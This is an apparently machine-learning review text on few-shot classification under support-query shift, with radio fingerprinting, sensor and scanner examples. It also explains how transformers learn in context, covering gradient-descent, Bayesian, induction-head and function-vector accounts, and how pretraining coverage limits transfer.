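A receiver might enrol a device once and need to recognise it for months. The support examples then come from one domain and the queries from another, a mismatch known as support-query shift. Prototypes cancel a shift that moves the examples and queries alike, but not one that moves only the queries.

In the earlier example, the prototypes are (1, 0) for class A and (4, 3) for class B, and a query from A is at (2, 1). If new conditions move only the query by (2, 2), it lands on B's prototype at (4, 3). Its squared distance is then 18 to A's prototype and 0 to B's, so the classifier chooses B with a probability of almost 1.

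Expanding the squares shows which displacements do harm. For a query z displaced by v,

‖z + v − c_B‖² − ‖z + v − c_A‖² = ‖z − c_B‖² − ‖z − c_A‖² − 2v·(c_B − c_A)

Only the part of v that lies along the line between the prototypes affects the decision. In the example, the difference is 8 − 2 = 6 before the shift. Subtracting the last term, 24, gives −18, so the label flips. A displacement of (0.6, 0.6) would be enough to flip it, whereas (2, −2) would leave the difference at 6.

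### Moving the examples to meet the queries

Bennequin, Bouvier and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Few-Shot Learning and Adaptation*, defined support-query shift as a separate problem and built three image collections to test it. Two contain photographs with artificial damage, such as noise or altered contrast, and each kind of damage is a domain. In the third, each domain is one person's handwriting. The test classes and test domains are new to the encoder.

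Their remedy, Transported Prototypes, uses optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to move one set of points onto another. It works as follows:

1. The encoder embeds the support examples and a batch of unlabelled queries.
2. The method computes the cost Cᵢⱼ of moving example i to query j, which is the squared distance between them.
3. It finds the plan π that minimises the total cost Σ πᵢⱼCᵢⱼ. With equal weights, every example must send out the same total amount and every query must receive the same total amount.
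4. It replaces each example with a weighted average of the queries it was sent to, ẑᵢ = Σⱼ πᵢⱼzⱼ / Σⱼ πᵢⱼ.
5. It averages the moved examples into prototypes and classifies the queries as usual.

Suppose the support set has one example of A at (1, 0) and one of B at (4, 3), and the displaced queries are at (4, 3), from A, and (7, 6), from B. Both queries are nearer to the B example, so ordinary prototypes label both of them B. Transport instead chooses the pairing of examples and queries with the smallest total squared distance. Pairing each example with the query of its own class gives 18 + 18 = 36, and the opposite pairing gives 72 + 0 = 72, so transport labels both queries correctly.

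The table gives accuracy in per cent. In the last column, the examples and queries come from the same unseen domain.

| Collection | Examples per class | Ordinary prototypes | Transported Prototypes | Transported, no shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged CIFAR-100 | 1 | 30.0 | 34.0 | 85.7 |
| Damaged CIFAR-100 | 5 | 42.8 | 49.7 | 88.5 |
| Damaged miniImageNet | 1 | 36.4 | 40.5 | 64.3 |
| Damaged miniImageNet | 5 | 47.6 | 59.9 | 75.2 |
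| Handwriting | 1 | 84.3 | 93.6 | 99.7 |

Transport helped on every test but recovered most of the lost accuracy only on handwriting. The 85.7% score on CIFAR-100 is surprisingly high for a four-layer network with one example per class, so the size of that gap is uncertain.

The method also works when added to an existing encoder. Bennequin and colleagues got higher accuracy on three of the five tests by applying transport only at inference than by applying it during training. Their full method also recomputes the batch normalisation statistics at inference, and leaving this out lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 4.7 points.

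Every task in the benchmark had equal numbers of queries from each class, which suits a method that gives every example an equal share. If both queries in the small example came from A, at (4, 3) and (3, 2), transport would still have to assign one of them to B. The optimal plan would assign the query at (4, 3) to B, mislabelling it.

Noisy features can also cause errors in transport. In *Dual Alignment Framework for Few-Shot Learning with Inter-Set and Intra-Set Shifts*, Jiang, Fang and colleagues study tasks in which images within the same support or query set also have different kinds of damage. They train a network to clean up the features before transport, and report an average relative improvement of 25.66% across three datasets.

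### Fingerprints that drift over time

Radio signals also change over time, which causes a similar mismatch. Hanna, Karunaratne and Cabric (2020), in *Open Set Wireless Transmitter Authorization*, found that false alarms fell as they trained on recordings from more days. The largest improvement came from adding a second recording made two months after the first. They recommend collecting signals from authorised devices over a long period, which captures some of the expected drift in the enrolment data.

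Abdul Razak, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS*, measured drift in ships' identity broadcasts on the Istanbul Strait. They trained an encoder on one recording session, froze it and stored the embeddings of the enrolled ships. Their system sums the distances from each new signal to the ten nearest stored embeddings, accumulates this evidence over successive signals and raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold.

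At least ten days later, the original threshold produced false alarms for 20.9% of genuine signal streams. Resetting it on the first quarter of the enrolled ships' new traffic reduced this to 5.3%, while the system still detected 88.8% of unknown transmitters. The stored embeddings and the encoder's weights stayed the same.

Abdul Razak and colleagues also measured how unusual genuine signals looked compared with the enrolment data. Their index was 1.00 when they split one session at random, 1.48 when the test signals came at least half an hour after enrolment, 1.53 after about five days and 1.61 after ten days or more. Most of the rise appeared within the first day, and a random split of one session did not show it at all. Few-shot scores may therefore be inflated when examples and queries come from the same recording.

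A receiver can also update its prototypes without new labels. Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Structure Anchoring With Capture-Aware Prototype Calibration for Cross-Environment RF Fingerprinting*, group unlabelled signals by recording session, because each device's cluster centre can shift differently from session to session. Their method keeps the encoder and source classifier fixed and uses provisional labels to estimate new prototypes for each session. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.926 on ten WiFi transmitters, in a test where the devices were about equally common.

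Real traffic is rarely so even, so an equal-share rule will assign some of a busy device's signals to other devices. In a later paper, *Pluggable Subband-Decoupled Fusion and Unlabeled Capture Prototype Calibration*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) replace this rule with a penalty for departing from equal shares.

The same paper shows a limit that updating the prototypes cannot overcome. Amplifier flaws leak a little power into frequencies that WiFi leaves empty, where echoes from walls do less damage to the fingerprint. A network that used only these frequencies scored 95.7% on clean signals from a new room but 4.7%, near chance, once the researchers added noise to lower the signal-to-noise ratio to 20 decibels. Their full system estimates the noise level from repeated parts of the signal and switches to the main frequencies when the leaked power is too weak.

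### Pilot signals as labelled examples

Ordinary wireless receivers face a related problem with every transmission, and they solve it with pilots, symbols the receiver knows in advance. A pilot is a labelled example in which the input is the received signal and the label is the symbol sent. Suppose a sender transmits +1 or −1 and the channel reverses the sign, so that a pilot of +1 arrives as −0.8. The receiver should then decode a later −0.8 as +1, although it should decode the same value as −1 if the channel preserves the sign. This is a concept shift, and the receiver needs the labelled pilot to detect it.

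Some recent receivers give the pilots and the new signal to one transformer with fixed weights, which is in-context learning in the strict sense. *Decision Feedback In-Context Symbol Detection over Block-Fading Channels* (2024) does this with GPT-2 and extends the context with symbols it has already decoded. These extra examples need no extra transmission time, but a decoding error adds a wrong label to the context. The method assumes the channel stays constant within each frame, so the pilots and the data share the same conditions.

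If the channel changes during a frame, the pilots go out of date, which is support-query shift on a scale of milliseconds or less. *In-Context Learning for Non-Stationary MIMO Equalization* (2025) modifies the transformer's attention along the lines of classical adaptive filters to handle this, and reports substantially better performance on changing channels. For tables of data, *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (2024) trains a transformer on synthetic datasets whose underlying rules change gradually over time, so that it learns to predict newer cases from old examples.

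### New scanners and gas sensors

Medical scanners, like radio receivers, differ from one another. In *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025) found that large pretrained models of tissue images still give different outputs when the same tissue is scanned on different machines. Their remedy adds a loss during fine-tuning, so it requires training.

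*Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2026) describes a careful test for methods that adapt to a new scanner using unlabelled images. It holds out one of three scanners, fits each method on half of that scanner's images, scores it on the other half, and then swaps the halves. Transported Prototypes, by contrast, adapts to the queries it classifies, so it needs a batch of queries before it can make its first prediction.

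Gas sensors drift with temperature, humidity and age, so users recalibrate them regularly. *Meta-LSQ* (2026) treats each week of readings from a roadside sensor as a few-shot task, with ten hours of reference measurements as the support set. The examples and queries come from the same week, which limits the drift between them. The method starts with a typical calibration curve learned from other weeks and corrects it with a closed-form calculation. With ten measurements, however, a standard Gaussian process that also shared information across weeks was more accurate and faster to train.

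*Online gas classification at the edge* (Juny Pina, Greatorex and Chicca, 2026) measured how many examples a classifier needs to tell three gases apart. The classifier's encoder is a fixed random projection, and a simple local rule sets the output layer's weights without gradients. Accuracy was 59.6% after one exposure to each gas, 80.1% after seven and 86.6% after 16. Guessing would give 33%, and accuracy peaked at 88.6%. The one-exposure result had a standard deviation of about 11 points across runs.

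Juny Pina and colleagues did not test the classifier on sensors that had drifted, so these figures only suggest how many examples a recalibration might need. Their encoder was not pretrained, but its 136 inputs included hand-chosen rates of change and ratios between sensors. Those choices supplied some of the prior knowledge that other methods get from source data.

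## How a transformer learns from examples in its context

The wireless receivers that decode data with the help of pilot symbols give a transformer the examples and the query together, in a single sequence:

x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …, xₙ, yₙ, x

The transformer must output the y that belongs to the last x. Its weights are the same for every sequence, so anything specific to the new task has to come from its computation on these 2n + 1 items. Brown and colleagues did not settle whether a language model learns a new task this way or recognises one from its training. Researchers have since proposed several mechanisms, which lead to different predictions for an unfamiliar domain.

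Linear regression is the easiest case to analyse. In *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) draw a weight vector w for each sequence and set each yᵢ to w·xᵢ plus a little noise. The input never contains w, so the model has to estimate it from the (xᵢ, yᵢ) pairs and apply the estimate to the last x.

### One attention layer as one gradient step

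Attention computes a key, a value and a search vector at every position. The search vector is usually called the "query", but here "query" means the input to predict. The output at a position is a weighted sum of the values at all positions, and a value's weight grows with the match between its key and that position's search vector. Ordinary attention gets the weights by applying a softmax to the dot products of the keys with the search vector, while linear attention uses the dot products directly as weights.

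von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proved that one layer of linear attention can reproduce one step of gradient descent on the examples. Take the linear model ŷ = w·x and the loss

L(w) = (1/2n) Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

Its gradient is (1/n) Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ. At w = 0 this equals −(1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ, so a step of size η from zero gives w = (η/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ. The prediction for the query is then

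ŷ = w·x = (η/n) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x)

Suppose each position of the attention layer holds a pair (xᵢ, yᵢ), and the last position holds (x, 0). The layer's matrices can be chosen so that the key at position i is xᵢ, the value is yᵢ, the search vector at the last position is x, and a final matrix multiplies the result by η/n. The output at the last position is then (η/n) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x), which is the same expression. Attention computes it by comparing x with each example, without first adding up the products yᵢxᵢ to form w, as gradient descent does.

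Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the query is 3 and the step size is 0.4.

1. By gradient descent, the gradient at zero is −(2×1 + 4×2)/2 = −5. The step gives a slope of 0.4 × 5 = 2, and the prediction is 2 × 3 = 6.
2. By attention, the query's products with the two inputs are 3 and 6. The weighted sum of the labels is 2×3 + 4×6 = 30, and multiplying by η/n = 0.2 gives 6.

Pretraining fixes the multiplier 0.2 along with the other weights. With two examples, this gives a step size of 0.4, which suits them exactly because it is one divided by their mean squared input, (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5. Inputs on another scale would need a different step size. A fixed multiplier also suits only one number of examples. If both examples appear twice, the sum doubles to 60 and the prediction to 12, although the repeated examples add no information. Letey and colleagues analyse a version that avoids this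 by dividing by the number of examples.

Several layers can take successive steps of gradient descent. In the construction by von Oswald and colleagues, each layer also subtracts the part of each example's label that the model already predicts, so the next layer works on the remaining errors. With a step size of 0.2, the slope in the worked example would be 1 after one layer, 1.5 after two and 1.75 after three, halving the distance to 2 each time.

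### The same step compares class averages

Suppose the task is classification, with labels +1 and −1 and K examples of each class, so that n = 2K. Write c₊ and c₋ for the averages of the two classes. The gradient step gives

w = (η/2K)(Σ₊ xᵢ − Σ₋ xᵢ) = (η/2)(c₊ − c₋)

The weight vector therefore points from one class average to the other, as it does in a prototype classifier. But the boundary from the gradient step passes through the origin, while the prototype boundary passes through the midpoint between the averages.

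In the earlier example, the prototypes were (1, 0) for A and (4, 3) for B, and the query (2, 1) was nearer to A. If A has the label +1 and B has −1, then c₊ − c₋ is (−3, −3). Its dot product with the query is −9, so the linear model classifies the query as B after one gradient step. Adding a bias term does not help when the classes are balanced, because the first step changes the bias by (η/n) Σ yᵢ, which is then zero.

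Centring helps. Subtracting the support average, (2.5, 1.5), moves the query to (−0.5, −0.5) and leaves the difference between the prototypes unchanged. The product is now +3, so the gradient step gives the same prediction as the prototype classifier.

The prediction formula is also a sum of the examples' labels weighted by similarity to the query, as in matching networks but without the softmax. So a single attention layer on fixed features can do no more than the frozen-encoder methods. A deep transformer can do more because its earlier layers may have changed the features in response to the examples.

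### What training produces

To test whether training finds the weights that were proved to exist, von Oswald and colleagues trained single layers of linear attention on random linear tasks, each with ten examples of ten-dimensional inputs. After a correction for overall scale, the trained matrices matched the constructed ones. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that this is the best possible solution for a single layer of linear attention.

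Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer, and matched an improved version that also transforms the inputs at each step. When each input and its label were given as separate items, a two-layer network learned to copy each label next to its input in the first layer and take a gradient step in the second, so it was only as accurate as one step of gradient descent.

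These networks were small and were all trained on regression. *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) objects that practical transformers use softmax attention and that the proofs need weights of a special form. In von Oswald and colleagues' experiments, a single softmax layer did not perform as well as a gradient step. Two softmax heads can approximate a gradient step by cancelling each other's errors, but this does not show that a language model pretrained on text does anything similar.

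### Inferring the task from the examples

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the text that language models learn from. A document usually keeps to one subject and format, so a model predicts it better if it infers what kind of document it is. They propose that a prompt full of examples triggers the same inference. If c stands for a task and S for the examples, the prediction is

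p(y | x, S) = Σ p(y | x, c) p(c | S), summed over the tasks c

where p(c | S) is proportional to p(c) p(S | c). The prior p(c) reflects how common the task was in pretraining, and p(S | c) measures how well the task explains the examples.

In the date example from the first section, suppose 80% of the dates in pretraining were American and 20% British, and that a label follows the format 95% of the time. One example that reads 04/05 as 4 May multiplies the British share by 0.95 and the American share by 0.05, giving 0.19 and 0.04, so the probability of the British format rises from 20% to 83%. A second such example raises it to 99%. A format with zero prior probability stays at zero however many examples support it.

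Xie and colleagues tested the idea on a small synthetic dataset built to have this kind of coherence. Transformers learned in context, and so did LSTMs, an older type of network that processes a sequence step by step, so the account does not depend on attention. The experiment also reproduced some odd behaviours of large models, such as sensitivity to the order of the examples and cases where a model did better with no examples. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian description to practical large models and also covers activation steering, in which a researcher changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations.

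The Bayesian and gradient accounts can be compared directly in one-dimensional regression. If the slopes in pretraining follow a normal distribution around zero with variance τ², and the noise is normal with variance σ², the best estimate of the slope is

Σ xᵢyᵢ / (Σ xᵢ² + σ²/τ²)

The Bayesian prediction divides the sum Σ xᵢyᵢ by a number that depends on the examples, whereas the gradient step multiplies it by the fixed number η/n. A single linear layer cannot adjust to the examples in this way, but a transformer with more layers can come closer to the Bayesian prediction. *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (Ma, Wang and Samworth, 2025) proves that a sufficiently large transformer, pretrained on enough tasks, comes arbitrarily close to it.

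### Copying what came before

Induction heads are a more specific mechanism. An attention head is one of several attention operations that run side by side in a layer. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains the mechanism with a text that mentions Michael Jordan and later repeats "Michael":

1. A head in an early layer records at each position which word came just before it. The position of "Jordan" now carries the information that "Michael" preceded it.
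2. At the second "Michael", a head in a later layer searches for positions that "Michael" preceded, finds "Jordan" and copies it as the prediction.

The procedure works for any pair of words, including pairs absent from the model's training data. In a few-shot prompt, it would return the label of an earlier example whose input matches the query.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) proposed induction heads as the main source of in-context learning. In small transformers with only attention layers, these heads appeared abruptly during training, just as the models became better at using their context, and removing them weakened this ability. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) found that, in a minimal in-context learning task, the training time before an induction head appears grows with the square of the context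 length.

Two studies from 2025 tested the idea on larger models, with opposite results. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* tested how well models predict synthetic sequences of tokens, the words or word pieces that a language model processes. With all induction heads switched off, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights did no better than chance. A model with 3 billion weights did much worse but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads had little effect.

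Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, removed attention heads from 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion weights and measured accuracy on 19 language tasks with ten examples each. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads, as long as another group, the function-vector heads, stayed in place.

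Part of the disagreement comes from different measures. The 2022 work measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads affect this measure more than function-vector heads do in most models, but that function-vector heads affect few-shot accuracy more. The tasks also differ. A model can complete a synthetic sequence that repeats earlier tokens by copying, but a few-shot query is usually an input that has not appeared before.

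### Moving a task from one prompt to another

Function vectors, or task vectors, are compact summaries of a task that a model forms while it processes the examples. Hendel and colleagues and Todd and colleagues discovered them independently. The key experiment, as Yin and Steinhardt describe it, transplants a task:

1. Run the model on many prompts that demonstrate one task, such as giving the opposite of a word, and average the output of each attention head.
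2. Build new prompts for the same task, but shuffle the labels among the examples so that they no longer show the rule.
3. Insert the averages from a few important heads into the model while it processes a shuffled prompt.

If the model now performs the task, the inserted vector must have carried the information that the shuffled examples lacked. Yin and Steinhardt summed the outputs of the top 2% of heads into one vector per task. Adding this vector to the activations restored most of the lost accuracy in all their models except one with 2.8 billion weights.

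The heads that carry these vectors mattered most for few-shot accuracy, and the gap between them and induction heads grew with model size. In the models whose training Yin and Steinhardt could follow, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads, but none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that copying may be a simpler skill that helps the model learn the more abstract one.

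### Recognising a stored task or computing a new one

A task vector could identify a task already stored in the weights or describe a new one. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) studied this difference in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, using a two-layer transformer whose training tasks they could control exactly.

In experiments by Gibson and colleagues, each task was a Markov chain with ten states, where the next state depends only on the current one, according to a table of probabilities. They generated K random tables, trained the network on sequences from them, and tested it on sequences from new tables. The network can predict the next state in two ways. It can count how often each state followed the current one earlier in the sequence, which works for any table, or it can work out which of the K tables produced the sequence and recall that table from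 its weights. Recall needs a shorter sequence but fails on new tables.

With fewer than about 94 tables, the networks learned to recall them. With more, they formed an induction head that counted, and this worked on new tables. But with up to an estimated 7,000 tables, networks that had learned to count eventually switched to recall with further training, because recall gave a lower loss on the training tables.

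The recall circuit embeds each pair of neighbouring states and averages these embeddings over the sequence to form its task vector, which is similar in form to the summary CNAPs computes from a support set. When Gibson and colleagues replaced the task vector from one table's sequence with one from another table's sequence, the network predicted according to the other table.

Task vectors can also work without stored tasks. In a simplified network with no induction head, a task vector supported accurate predictions for new tables, but this required many training tables and a vector with roughly as many dimensions as a table has entries (100 here).

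### Arbitrary and flipped labels

Researchers don't control a language model's pretraining tasks this precisely, so they change the labels in the examples instead. Suppose the examples sort sentences into "animal" and "food", and researchers swap the two labels. A model that only recognises the task will ignore the swap, while a model that learns the mapping from the examples will swap its answers. Researchers can also test this with arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", because pretraining cannot have taught the model which label goes with which class.

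Gao and Gao (2026) used both tests in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*. They measured the margin, the logarithm of the probability of the correct label divided by that of the other label. A margin of 2 means that the correct label is about seven times as likely. The examples and the meanings of the words favour the same answer when the labels are ordinary words, but opposite answers when the labels are exchanged. So half the sum of the two margins measures the influence of the examples, and half the difference measures the influence of word meaning. The table shows the results for four sizes of the Qwen3 language model.

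| Weights | Ordinary labels | Exchanged labels | Influence of examples | Influence of word meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 4 billion | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8 billion | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

In the smallest model, the influences of the examples and the word meanings cancelled out. In the largest, the examples had more influence, making the correct exchanged label nearly three times as likely as the other. Wei and colleagues had also found that only large models follow flipped labels. Training the 4-billion-parameter model to follow instructions multiplied both influences by about 2.5, leaving their ratio almost unchanged.

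All four models also handled arbitrary labels, with average margins from 0.3 to 2.4. They must have learned from the prompt which label went with which class. The classes, such as animals and food or good and bad experiences, were already familiar from pretraining.

### A lookup keyed by class

Gao and Gao traced how three models with 3 to 4 billion weights make these predictions. The process in Qwen3-4B, with a dozen labelled sentences in the prompt, is roughly this:

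1. About twenty heads in the middle layers copy the class of each sentence to the position of the label after it. That position now holds a key, the class, and a value, the label.
2. Two heads work out the class of the query sentence.
3. About ninety heads in the upper layers compare the query's class with the keys and collect the labels that match.
4. Later layers turn the collected labels into a prediction. About two dozen heads push against the most recent label, which offsets a bias towards it.

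To test this, Gao and Gao copied activations between prompts that differed in one respect. Swapping the two labels throughout a prompt changed the answer, and the values in layers 21 to 29 accounted for 86% of the effect. When they replaced one sentence with a sentence of the other class, the keys in those layers accounted for most of the effect. Replacing it with another sentence of the same class changed the margin by only 0.08, so the wording hardly mattered.

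The lookup also works only if some label has occurred twice, a requirement that a prototype classifier doesn't have. Early heads detect whether a label has repeated. If none has, the heads in step 3 attend to the first position in the prompt and return nothing useful. With one example per class, the model gave the right label about 20% of the time, compared with 60 to 80% with two examples and 96% with six.

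Pretraining may create the switch because labels in ordinary text often follow no consistent rule. Gao and Gao trained small transformers from scratch and found no switch when labels that occurred once were always reliable. When they made the answers to prompts with such labels unpredictable, a switch appeared in all four networks that learned the task. A language model can therefore learn from pretraining both how to use examples and when to ignore them.

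### Which accounts are compatible

The Bayesian account describes what a model computes, and the other accounts describe how, so they can all be true. Gibson and colleagues found that each circuit in their networks matched an ideal Bayesian predictor. The recall networks predicted as if only the training tables existed, while the counting networks predicted as if any table were possible.

Gao and Gao report finding no step that resembles a gradient update. This conflicts with the gradient account less than it seems to, because a single gradient step from zero weights also gives a similarity-weighted sum of labels, much like their lookup. The accounts differ when there are several steps, since gradient descent then works on the errors left by earlier steps and the lookup does nothing similar. Gradient descent describes small transformers trained on regression well, but there is little evidence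 for it in language models that label sentences.

Some of the dispute over induction heads may also come from how each paper identifies them. Gao and Gao describe the heads that collect the labels as induction heads that match on class. Yin and Steinhardt identified induction heads using repeated sequences of random tokens, a test that could miss heads that match on meaning. The evidence also comes only from models with up to 8 billion weights, a small fraction of the number in GPT-3.

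### What each account predicts for an unfamiliar domain

Exact copying should transfer to any domain, because it works even on random tokens. But it requires a repeated input, and a new hospital scan or radio signal never exactly repeats an earlier one. A model that recalls stored tasks should fail on a new task, perhaps by confidently applying the stored task that best fits the examples.

The gradient account gives more reason to expect that a transformer can learn new rules. One or more gradient steps can fit a rule that pretraining never contained, provided the rule is close to linear in the features computed by the earlier layers and the step size suits the new inputs.

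In the Bayesian account, how well a transformer learns a new task from examples depends on how much prior probability pretraining gave to that task. Ma and colleagues give an upper limit on the error with two parts, the error of the ideal Bayesian prediction and the error from the transformer's imperfect imitation of that prediction. The second part grows when the test tasks were rare in pretraining. If a kind of task made up 1% of pretraining and all of the test, this part grows by a factor of ten, the square root of 100. If the task never occurred in pretraining, the limit is infinite and guarantees nothing. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) derives an error limit that also grows with the distance between pretraining and test tasks, but measures that distance differently.

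The class-keyed lookup should work with new labels but not with classes the model does not represent. Gao and Gao tested this with rules about the parity of a word, its third letter or the digits in the input. Accuracy stayed at chance (50%) however many examples the prompt contained. When they wrote the missing class information into the label positions by hand, accuracy rose to 71%. The rest of the circuit could therefore use that information, but the examples alone had not supplied it.

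## What pretraining must cover for in-context learning to transfer

The one-step learner from the previous section works only in conditions like those it was trained in. Its step size of 0.4 suited the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4). Suppose the inputs in a new domain are twice as large but the true slope is still 2, so the examples are (2, 4) and (4, 8) and the query is 6.

1. The gradient at zero is −(4×2 + 8×4)/2 = −20.
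2. The step gives a slope of 0.4 × 20 = 8, where the true slope is 2.
3. The prediction is 8 × 6 = 48, where the answer is 12.

Least squares divides by the sum of the squared inputs and gets the correct slope, 40/20 = 2. Multiplying the inputs by s multiplies the one-step learner's slope by s², so halving the inputs would give a slope of 0.5. More examples on the new scale would not help, because the average gradient would stay the same.

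### Larger inputs, larger outputs

*Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) notes that a transformer trained on linear regression can fail in settings where least squares performs well. It then lets the input distribution vary between training prompts and proves that training still reaches the best weights available to the model.

A single linear layer can predict poorly even with the best available weights. If pretraining contains both the original examples and the doubled ones, the layer has to use one step size for both. The step size that minimises the total squared error on the two queries is about 0.105. With it, the layer predicts 12.6 on the larger scale, where the answer is 12, but 1.6 on the smaller scale, where the answer is 6.

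Standard transformers tolerate some distribution shift. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) trained them from scratch on linear functions and found that they nearly matched least squares on new functions. They still worked when the prompts differed from the training data or the query came from a different distribution than the examples.

The one-step learner can handle larger outputs because doubling every label doubles its prediction. Transformers with softmax attention and feed-forward layers may not scale their predictions this way. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) trained a 12-layer transformer on problems with 20 examples of five inputs each, then changed only the distribution of the targets. Gradient descent handles such a change easily, but the transformer did badly. A different architecture, applied repeatedly to refine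 its answer, had 10,000 times less error than the transformer on the unfamiliar targets.

*Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a careful way to test whether in-context learning transfers across scales. The test keeps the underlying function and the sampled points the same, and enlarges either the outputs or the range of the inputs. It divides the squared error by the average squared target so that larger outputs alone do not increase the measured error.

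### An exact formula for linear regression

The tasks can also differ between pretraining and use. Letey and colleagues calculated the exact effect of this difference for a single layer of linear attention. Their layer resembles the one-step learner, but it uses a matrix instead of a single step size, so it can treat each direction of the input differently.

Each task is a weight vector w. The covariance matrix C_train describes the directions in which the pretraining tasks point and how strongly, and C_test does the same for the test tasks. For inputs with many dimensions d, the error is

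error = e_scalar + (1/d) tr(C_test K)

The general term e_scalar depends on the test tasks only through their average size. The misalignment term compares C_test with a matrix K that depends on the pretraining conditions. K has the same directions as C_train but in reverse order of strength, so it is large where the pretraining tasks were weak. Letey and colleagues proved this reversal when there are enough pretraining sequences, and they conjecture that it always holds. Error is therefore largest for test tasks that point in directions pretraining neglected.

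A simplified case shows why. Assume unlimited distinct pretraining tasks and plentiful sequences. The layer first makes a rough estimate of w from the examples, then multiplies the estimate in each direction by

λ / (λ + σ)

Here λ is the variance of the pretraining tasks along that direction, and σ is the noise left in the estimate because the context is finite. In Letey and colleagues' main simulations, with two examples per input dimension, σ is 0.505 and the average λ is 1. The table shows the results for three directions.

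| Variance of pretraining tasks (λ) | Share of the true weight recovered | Squared share lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 76% | 0.06 |
| 0.4 | 44% | 0.31 |
| 0 | 0% | 1.00 |

The layer ignores a direction that no pretraining task used, because its multiplier for that direction is zero. The multiplier is part of the weights, so the examples in the prompt can't change it, however many there are.

### When more varied pretraining hurts

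Pretraining on a larger number of distinct tasks usually lowers the error when the test tasks resemble the pretraining tasks, but Letey and colleagues found that it can raise the error when the test tasks are unlike the pretraining tasks.

This happens because of noise from the limited examples. A layer pretrained on a few tasks uses only a few directions. Each further direction it learns to use adds some noise, so using it is worthwhile only if the test tasks have signal there. If the test tasks lie along a direction that remains weak in pretraining, the layer picks up noise from the other directions and still misses most of the signal.

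For the same reason, pretraining on the distribution of tasks that the model will meet in use is not always best. Letey and colleagues compared families of tasks in which a few directions are strong and the rest fade gradually. When there were few distinct pretraining tasks, error was lower if pretraining concentrated on the strong directions more than the test tasks did. Too much concentration raised the error again, and the advantage shrank as the number of tasks grew. With pretraining fixed, test tasks are easiest when they all lie along its strongest direction, easier even than tasks drawn from the pretraining distribution.

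Letey and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer with softmax attention and feed-forward layers, and tested it on many different task covariances. The misalignment term had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the resulting errors, compared with 0.96 for a simpler measure that uses the inverse of C_train in place of K, and 0.39 for a standard index of similarity between matrices. These correlations reflect only the order of the errors, and the transformer was solving linear regression with test tasks along the same set of directions, so the result is weaker evidence about language models.

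### Pretraining on extreme tasks

Real pretraining data contain a few very common kinds of task and many rare ones. Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, studied how the rare ones affect transfer. Their theory treats the trained model as an ideal Bayesian predictor, with the pretraining distribution π as its prior. After T examples from a task θ, the main part of the upper limit on the error in identifying the task is proportional to

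(1/T) log(1/π(θ))

An unusual task therefore needs more examples, and how many more depends on how quickly π falls off away from its centre. Suppose a task is a single number, and compare two pretraining distributions with mean 0 and variance 1: a normal distribution and a rescaled Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom. The t-distribution has heavy tails, so extreme values are rare but much more common than under the normal.

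For a task at 10, log(1/π) is about 51 under the normal distribution and about 10 under the heavy-tailed one, so the model pretrained on normally distributed tasks would need about five times as many examples to reach the same limit. For a task at 1, the values are 1.4 and 1.8, so the normal distribution is slightly better for ordinary tasks.

Heavy tails have a drawback when pretraining contains few distinct tasks, because a few extreme tasks dominate a small sample and make it unrepresentative of the whole distribution. Azizian and Hasan prove an upper bound on the gap between training error and error on new tasks, and this bound grows as the tails get heavier. They also trained transformers on linear regression with 64 examples per prompt. With unlimited pretraining tasks, light tails did best under small shifts and heavy tails under large ones. With few tasks, heavy tails lost their advantage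 under large shifts.

In-context learning also needs more pretraining tasks when successive items in a sequence depend strongly on each other. In experiments on random processes with long memory, cutting pretraining tasks from 5,000 to 500 tripled the error for the process with the strongest dependence but barely changed it for the one with the weakest.

### Guarantees and what they assume

The limit from Azizian and Hasan requires that pretraining gave the test task some probability. Liu and colleagues drop this requirement by measuring the shift as a Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into another. They show that, for a fixed model,

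|error on test tasks − error on pretraining tasks| ≤ C × distance

Suppose every pretraining task has a slope of 2 and every test task has a slope of 2.1. The two sets of tasks don't overlap, but the distance between them is at most 0.1 times the average size of the inputs, so the limit stays small unless C is large.

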